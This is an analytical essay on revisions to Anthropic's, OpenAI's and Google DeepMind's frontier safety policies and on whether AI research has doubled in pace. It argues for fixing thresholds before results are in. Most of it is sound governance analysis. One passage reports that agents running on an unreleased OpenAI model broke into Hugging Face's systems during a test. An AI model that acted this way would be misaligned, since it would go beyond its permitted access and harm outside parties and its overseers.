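Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, matched dangerous abilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and specified tests in advance. Models at the time needed only ASL-2, while ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, replaced the prespecified tests with an affirmative case, an argument from all the available evidence that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted. It also considered it impractical for the board to approve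 tests beforehand, because its best tests changed so often.

It is hard to say whether this made the policy stricter or looser. An affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the company, as an equivalence test does, so unclear evidence should count against releasing a model with ordinary safeguards. But the company can choose the evidence after seeing the results.

The same revision removed two numbers. One was the 1% of computing power that version 1.0 had set aside for elicitation. Version 2.0 instead asked testers to match the effort they expected from real adversaries. This standard is more relevant, but two people could disagree widely about how much effort it requires.

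The other number was a safety buffer, measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. The tests had to give a warning while a model was at least a sixfold increase away from the threshold. If Anthropic tested again after a fourfold increase, a model that had just passed would still need another 1.5-fold increase (6 ÷ 4) to reach the threshold. Version 2.0 requires only informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic's reason was that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. This is believable, since a precise buffer is of little use if nobody can measure how far a model is from the threshold. But an informal estimate made after the test is easier to adjust than a number fixed beforehand.

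Version 2.0 also downgraded the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. A model that reached this threshold would have needed ASL-3 safeguards under version 1.0, but under version 2.0 it reaches a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original level to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed abilities at that level called for ASL-3.

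### The dispute over the replication threshold

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also listed the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

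The remaining item is more contentious. Version 1.0 named placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, but Anthropic had used different tasks in its latest evaluations without first amending the policy. On a strict reading, the company departed from its own threshold and then rewrote it. Anthropic concedes that an ambiguity in the old policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update", but says the new tasks better tested the policy's standard, which was whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It judged that this and the other shortfalls posed minimal risk.

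The reply is a reasonable defence of the new tasks, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have changed the policy first. Lakens's questions about deviations apply here. The change may have made the conclusion more valid, and it may also have made a reassuring conclusion easier to reach. Scores on the old tasks would help to show whether it did either, but Anthropic's account doesn't include any, so readers can't tell whether the switch affected the result for any model. The missing elicitation techniques add to the uncertainty, although Anthropic thought a large effect was unlikely.

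The list resembles the table of deviations that Willroth and Atherton recommend, and it is better than what most scientists provide. Its main weakness is that the company that departed from the plan also judged how much the departures mattered.

### A promise dropped and a safeguard activated

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective March 31, 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into two levels. But it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups, so it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

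This promise came closer to preregistration than any other commitment in the original policy, because it would have required Anthropic to write down the next set of tests before it had a model that might fail them. The practical objection is sound, because a model can be close to a dangerous level in biology and far from one in cybersecurity. But Anthropic could have answered it by promising to define the next test separately for each ability.

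On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a government with great resources. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by them. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from many users getting past a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model in any case.

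Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its new model Claude Opus 4. It said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that this one had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had. It described the decision as precautionary and provisional.

This decision shows that an affirmative case can work against the company that makes it. Anthropic treated an inconclusive result as a reason for stronger safeguards, as the final row of the uplift plan in the previous section required. A company using a fixed test with a numerical cut-off might have found that the model fell just short and released it with ordinary protections.

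The timing of version 2.2 is less reassuring, because Anthropic relaxed a standard just before it first had to meet it. Staff preparing to apply the standard may have read it more closely and noticed requirements that made little sense, or they may have found it too hard to meet. The timing fits both explanations. Anthropic could have avoided this doubt about its motives by making the change in October 2024, when it rewrote the ASL-3 standards, because its argument about insiders did not depend on anything it later learned about Opus 4.

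### Anthropic's third version

The largest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

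Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix keeps a conditional form of the old commitment for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. The commitment used to depend on what Anthropic's model could do and how well the company had protected it, but now it also depends on what competitors are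 doing, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to judge. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances, but did not commit it to doing so.

The new commitment is plainly looser than the old one, and defenders and critics mostly disagree about whether the old promise was credible. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise that promise, and GovAI would rather companies be honest about their constraints than make promises they won't keep.

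Version 3.0 also made reporting more regular. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models and safeguards every three to six months. If it later departs from the practices a report describes, it must return to them or disclose noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to reach them. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were correct. Readers can therefore see more easily when Anthropic changes course, though the policy also gives the company more freedom to do so.

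Later revisions were smaller. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now covers a model that would let a well-resourced team do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. It applies only to weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.

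This wording covers more kinds of attacker than the threshold for state programmes in version 2.1, but it seems to require more of the model, which must replace a leading specialist from design to use. A model could meet either description without meeting the other, so it is unclear whether the threshold has become stricter.

The log ends with version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. It revised the threshold for automated AI research, which version 3.1 had already clarified. It also loosened one safeguard and tightened another. Anthropic now had to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely, but it also had to disclose every redaction in the public version.

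### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023, with models rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. Version 2, published in April 2025, kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, accepts that the lower levels had little practical effect, since every decent model would reach at least Medium and people agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. It still describes their removal as a loss, because outsiders could use them to follow a model's progress. A company that reports only whether a model is High reveals less about how quickly its models are approaching that level.

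OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a risk it tracked under the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company planned to address political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. By then, OpenAI had already tested several models for persuasion, and in August 2024 it had rated GPT-4o as Medium. Dropping the category removed a test that a later model might have failed, but it lifted no safeguard from GPT-4o, because the Medium rating had not restricted that model's release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, includes harmful manipulation, so the subject is again part of the company's formal risk management.

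Other changes made the framework stricter, or at least clearer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, praises the second for its more sensible structure and for addressing the risk that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could do harm inside the company. It criticizes the planned safeguards because the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work. It also points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. OpenAI could therefore replace every test without revising the framework.

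Version 2 let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's later policy also made some of its obligations depend on what competitors did.

### A threshold that may be impossible to measure

Version 2 made AI self-improvement a separate category. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI defines in two ways. The early sign is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The late sign is a generation of progress, such as the step from the company's o1 model to o3, taking one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, with that pace lasting several months.

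Critics object that nobody can measure this. The late sign has numbers, unlike most thresholds, but it depends on what counts as a generation. If four weeks is one-fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, a generation then took about 20 weeks. A later generation that took five weeks would have taken a quarter of that time, so the model would not have reached Critical. But if the comparison used a different pair of 2024 models that were 30 weeks apart, five weeks would be one-sixth, and the model would have reached Critical. The definition does not specify which pair to use, and the people who choose will already know how long the new generation took.

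The late sign would also come too late to be much use, because a company that waited three months to confirm a pace of four weeks per generation would have built about three more generations by then. The early sign is meant to give warning before then, but OpenAI has not specified a test for a superhuman scientist.

Despite this objection, the threshold has some use. An extreme case would be obvious under any definition, and people inside the company could notice it without an agreed formula. The threshold is harder to apply in borderline cases, where people could most easily disagree about whether OpenAI had to stop.

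### Astra and the rules for Critical models

OpenAI did not change its Critical threshold for cyberattacks while it assessed whether Astra had crossed it. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI used the same definition on September 1, when it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

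OpenAI did change its tests after Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Changing a test after seeing the result can lower an inconvenient score, and a score of 100% could only stay the same or fall. But Astra also did well on the new set, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then found that it could break out of a protected web browser and take control of an operating system.

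The response to the threshold was less settled. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted in discussing version 2 that the company had yet to specify what it would do about Critical models. The framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, but other work continued. Whether this deviated from the framework depends on whether the halt applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out Critical, and whether the new controls counted as the missing safeguards. The company's posts do not settle either point.

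OpenAI was also dealing with a security incident in which agents running on another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it launched the model two days later with its *Safety overview* (2026).

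OpenAI therefore worked out what a Critical model required after it knew that it probably had one. It had strong evidence that its safeguards had improved, since Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the September 1 post does not give a minimum refusal rate for release, so readers cannot tell whether the safeguards met a standard that OpenAI had set beforehand.

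OpenAI is now changing the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the August rewrite to models that were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document written mostly in 2023. OpenAI said it wanted to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect the abilities of future models. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a structured safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was working on a framework to codify the practice. This would add an earlier check, but the proposal does not show whether OpenAI will keep, raise or lower its existing thresholds.

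### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The February revision recommended a security level for each threshold and set out an approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control. In September, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

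Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a closely related danger to its own. Both companies could cite the same uncertainty about how much AI systems can change people's minds, which OpenAI treated as a reason to rely on usage rules and Google DeepMind as a reason to set a threshold. A new threshold makes a framework stricter on paper, but readers can't tell from the date it was added whether the company had already tested its models and knew they would pass.

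### Direction, timing and disclosure

The table sorts the main changes. "Looser" means the company has fewer or weaker obligations than before, whether or not it had a good reason for the change.

| Change | Direction | Timing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: affirmative case replaces specified tests | Unclear | After a year of testing | Logged with reasons |
| Anthropic, October 2024: replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Looser | After tests that used different tasks | Logged with reasons; switch of tasks disclosed afterwards |
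| Anthropic, October 2024: sixfold buffer dropped | Looser | After tests in one domain were not designed to establish it | Logged with reasons; shortfall disclosed |
| Anthropic, March 2025: threshold added for state weapons programmes | Stricter | Before the company judged any model to have reached it | Logged |
| Anthropic, March 2025: promise to define the next tests dropped | Looser | Seven weeks before it first activated ASL-3 | Logged with reasons |
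| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Looser | Eight days before it first activated ASL-3 | Logged with reasons |
| Anthropic, February 2026: implied commitment to pause removed | Looser | Before the situation that prompted it, according to Anthropic | Explained in the policy and a separate post |
| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons threshold revised | Unclear | Unclear | Brief log entry and marked-up text |
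| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion dropped | Looser | After it had rated models for persuasion | Public |
| OpenAI, April 2025: misalignment inside the company addressed | Stricter | Unclear | Public |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026: safeguards chosen for a Critical model | Unclear | After it could not rule out Critical | Public |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: manipulation threshold added | Stricter | Unclear | Public |

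Half of these changes loosen the rules and a quarter tighten them, but they differ in importance. Removing a commitment to pause matters more than rewording a threshold. A company also spends little by adding a threshold that its models are far from reaching, but it can save a lot of money and time by relaxing a rule that is about to apply.

Several of the changes that loosened a rule came shortly before or after the rule began to matter. A company trying to avoid its obligations would produce that pattern, but so would one that learned from experience, because people discover most of the faults in a rule when they first try to use it. An outsider cannot tell from the dates alone which explanation is right, but can use them to decide which changes to examine most closely.

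The companies have been more open about their changes than the medical researchers in the Oxford sample, who seldom declared the outcomes they added. But disclosing a new rule does not show what would have happened under the old one. OpenAI (2026) came closer to showing this in Astra's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. When it revised some of the alignment tests after release, it added a dated note to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

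## One threshold applied: has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research in its safety policy. The threshold exists because AI systems that speed up AI research could bring on every other dangerous ability before people are prepared for it. In the months before the announcement, Anthropic reworded the threshold, surveyed its staff about it and estimated its own rate of progress. METR examined much of the evidence, so outsiders know more than usual about how a company reached its conclusion.

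### From one researcher's job to the pace of a field

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It would reach the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

In 2026, the company moved to a new standard, which AI would meet by compressing two years of progress into one. It revised the details in April and described the changes as mostly clarifications, though some were substantive.

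A further revision took effect on July 8, a week before the date for which Anthropic next had to assess its models. It covered the case where good ideas become harder to find and progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools bring it back up to normal. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, yet nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of a self-reinforcing speed-up and a steady trend might simply continue. That is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

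Anthropic can now meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
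- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The disputes of late 2026 were all about dramatic acceleration.

### What "double the rate" means

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate has a larger effect than the phrase suggests. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Growth of 18 times would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of g in a year and actually grows by a factor of G, the acceleration is

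r = ln G / ln g

An acceleration of 1.97 would turn ninefold growth into 76-fold growth, just short of the 81 needed.

If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold improvement, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers would have to speed up even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the required increase in labour may now be about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

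Measures of researchers' productivity therefore cannot show directly whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that this means each researcher's effective output has at least doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some colleagues disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output would fall well short of doubling the pace of progress. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports another of the company's measures. It has the same limitation, because a company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI without moving twice as fast.

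### What the wording leaves open

The definition of dramatic acceleration is more exact than most capability thresholds, but it still leaves at least five choices to whoever applies it.

| Choice | What the policy specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | "Aggregate capabilities" | Which tests to combine and how to scale the scores |
| Baseline period | Progress must be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations, in each case without significant AI help | When AI help became significant, and what counts as a generation |
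| Models | Nothing | Whether to include models that the company uses but has not released |
| AI's share | A substantial part of the doubling, judged by plausibility | How large a part, and how to estimate it |
| Type of evidence | Observation or expectation | How far ahead to look, and how confident to be |

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether the pace counts as doubled. Suppose a company's index rose by an average of 10 points a year before AI helped much, and by 12 points a year in the fastest stretch of that period. If it now rises by 20 points a year, the pace is twice the average but only 1.67 times that of the fastest stretch. Anthropic's policy requires the stricter comparison but does not specify the dates.

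### A survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

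METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

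The framing may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five people nevertheless gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But even if everyone was honest, the procedure could move the result in only one direction. Some of the other eleven may also have misunderstood the threshold and answered too low, and nobody went back to ask them. The researcher in Gelman's example, who looks closely only at participants who spoil the hypothesis, makes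 the same mistake.

Anthropic concluded that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. However, one had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic explained that the person "was clearly answering something different", and METR expected the company to correct the report.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR also thought the survey question was too narrow. If AI carried out every experiment while humans chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without AI fully replacing any researcher.

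Surveys about AI's effect on work are hard to interpret even with better wording. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but said the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times.

### Just under two

By August, Anthropic was estimating the pace of progress directly. That month's *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of July 15. SiliconANGLE reported that the company did not believe the pace had doubled but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

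The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

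METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR published its review in November, so for about three months the public had only the company's wording. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report itself but had not.

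The estimate of 1.97 is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below 2, so the verdict depends on whether Anthropic must show that the threshold was crossed or that it was not. In August, Anthropic treated the threshold as unmet because the evidence did not show a doubling. In May 2025, it had activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a biological threshold. Under that rule, the August estimate would have counted as a crossing. For automated research, the policy requires only that Anthropic "determine" that the conditions hold, and does not specify which rule applies.

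The baseline was also uncertain. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, although it thought AI had since become a key reason the faster pace was continuing. If so, part of 2025 might qualify as fast progress without significant AI help. Including that period would raise the baseline and make the later acceleration look smaller, but leaving it out would count progress that AI did not cause toward the doubling.

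### METR's estimate of about two

METR carried out a separate investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to use the models themselves. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

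Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. In Anthropic's example, a speedup of 1.3 times would mean 17-fold growth in a year, and 3 times would mean 729-fold growth.

Part of the evidence was an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of a measure that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. METR's main analysis found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and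 that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, the data could instead fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

The scale of the index matters even more. Suppose a company's models progress from solving ordinary tasks to hard ones in the first year, and from hard tasks to very hard ones in the second. If the index places hard tasks 10 points above ordinary ones and very hard tasks another 20 points higher, the pace of progress doubled in the second year. If the second gap is only 11 points, progress was 1.1 times as fast, even though the models solved the same tasks. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

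METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. That figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR gave this little weight.

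According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest stretch of progress without significant AI help, and METR's comparison period may not have been that stretch. METR also recognised that relatively slow progress before late 2025 could have made the later increase look larger.

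Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety concern as well as a commercial one, since the threshold exists because of the dangers of rapid progress. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe where redactions mattered, but readers have to rely heavily on its judgement.

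### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic gave its answer in a prospectus, a document that describes a company and its risks to potential investors. Zinner compared three versions. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. The second version also warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

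On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on its general pace of improvement and its expectations for later models, not on the performance of its existing models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had reported that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling.

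A good reason to allow this is that a clear trend in benchmark scores, like OpenAI's late sign of self-improvement, appears only after much of the faster research has happened. But an expectation gives the company more freedom than an observation does. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

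What the determination requires Anthropic to do is also unclear. The policy lists several plans for this threshold, including ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of critical AI development work. It also requires an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming such a model, so readers cannot tell whether the review requirement now applies. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

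The verdict went against Anthropic's apparent interest. The company was about to sell shares to the public, yet it announced that it had reached a danger level it could have kept describing as close but unmet. Deliberate bias towards a reassuring answer is therefore less likely in November than in August, when the public wording was milder than the private wording. But Anthropic's interests were mixed, because a company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus can face legal trouble, and some investors may welcome news that its research is speeding up.

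### What a plan from January 2026 would have settled

An analysis plan written in January 2026 would have prevented most of the arguments about the February survey. It could have specified the number of participants, neutral wording and a finer answer scale. It could also have required Anthropic to follow up with every participant or none, and to report missing answers as missing.

For the pace of progress, Anthropic could have registered something like this:

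> We will measure progress with a named version of AECI and a stated scale of task difficulty. We will include every model from the day most employees can use it. The baseline will be our fastest progress over three named model generations before 2025. We will treat the threshold as met unless the whole confidence interval is below 2.

With this plan, readers would have known before the estimate was published that any interval reaching 2 would trigger the threshold. METR and Anthropic would not have had to argue in August about whether an estimate of 1.97 meant "less than two" or "roughly two". Anthropic could instead have announced in advance that the whole interval must be above 2, in which case the August result would clearly not have met the threshold.

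A plan written in January would have predated the April revision and would not have covered the July question about steady progress. Anthropic could still have changed the definition but reported the August result under both the old and new wording, as Willroth and Atherton recommend for serious deviations. Readers could then have seen whether the change affected the answer.

Fixing the index in advance would have been riskier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. An index that worked in January might have run out of difficult tasks by October and then understated the acceleration. The plan could have included a rule for adding harder tasks. But choosing one scale of difficulty in advance would only have stopped people from picking a convenient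 one later, without making that scale correct. If several scales fit the data equally well, the plan should have required reporting the whole range from 1.1 to 2.9.

No plan could have settled how much of the acceleration AI caused, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved in 2026 without its models. Anthropic could randomly assign some projects to be done without AI and compare how quickly they finish, but this would measure the effect on those projects rather than on the company's overall progress. Even if a plan specified how to estimate AI's share, researchers could reasonably reject the estimate.

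A plan could have made a forecast possible to check, though not accurate. Anthropic could have published a hash of a dated forecast of its next models' scores, then released the forecast once it was no longer sensitive. The November determination has no public size or date, so outsiders will find it hard to say that the forecast was wrong even if progress slows.

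## Whether safety thresholds should be fixed before results are in

Anthropic could have avoided most of the arguments about its research threshold by writing an analysis plan in January 2026. That doesn't mean every developer should fix its thresholds in advance, because a plan can also commit a company to a bad test or a harmful response.

### The argument for deciding first

The case for fixing a threshold before the results are in rests on three claims:

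1. Test results are often ambiguous, so the verdict depends on how people choose to read them.
2. A verdict that a model is dangerous costs the developer most once the model is ready to sell.
3. People who can still choose the criterion tend to choose one that gives the verdict they want.

If all three are true, developers that choose their criteria after testing will too often conclude that dangerous models are safe.

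There is strong evidence that results are ambiguous. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute shifted models' average scores by ten points or more just by changing token limits and the number of attempts. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's acceleration. Some results would hold under any reasonable choice of method, so the argument matters mainly for models near a threshold.

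The claim about cost is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured that cost. By the time a model is ready, its developer has paid for the training and may have promised the model to customers. Karnofsky, who led the writing of the third version of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring a model over one of the old policy's higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would have required a pause or slowdown. But the cost depends on what the developer must do when a model crosses the threshold. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it could still release the model.

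Most of the evidence that people choose convenient criteria comes from other fields. Medical researchers switch outcomes without disclosing it, and economists who write complete plans show fewer signs of p-hacking than those who don't. For AI developers, the best evidence is testimony. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He was arguing for a change that would relieve the pressure, so he had a reason to emphasise it, but he also had a reason not to embarrass his employer. Developers still sometimes reach inconvenient verdicts, as OpenAI did with Astra.

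The argument also assumes that a criterion written in advance will be good enough to act on. Critics of fixed thresholds mostly dispute that assumption.

### Tests that go out of date

Anthropic mainly objects that prespecified tests become outdated quickly and may miss the real danger, and both objections are sound. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests, so a rule based on those tests would have been of little use by early 2026.

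Psychologists write a new preregistration plan for each experiment, and a developer could write one for each model shortly before testing it, rather than choosing its tests years ahead. The company's board could approve the threshold and let staff deposit each test plan with an outside body, so the board would not have to approve every test.

Registering a plan late gives a company more opportunity to choose a convenient test. Developers use their models informally during training, so by the final week they have a good idea of which tests a model would pass. Registering early reduces this problem, but the plan is more likely to contain an obsolete test. A company could reduce both problems by registering the kind of task and the amount of elicitation early, then adding the specific tasks just before the test.

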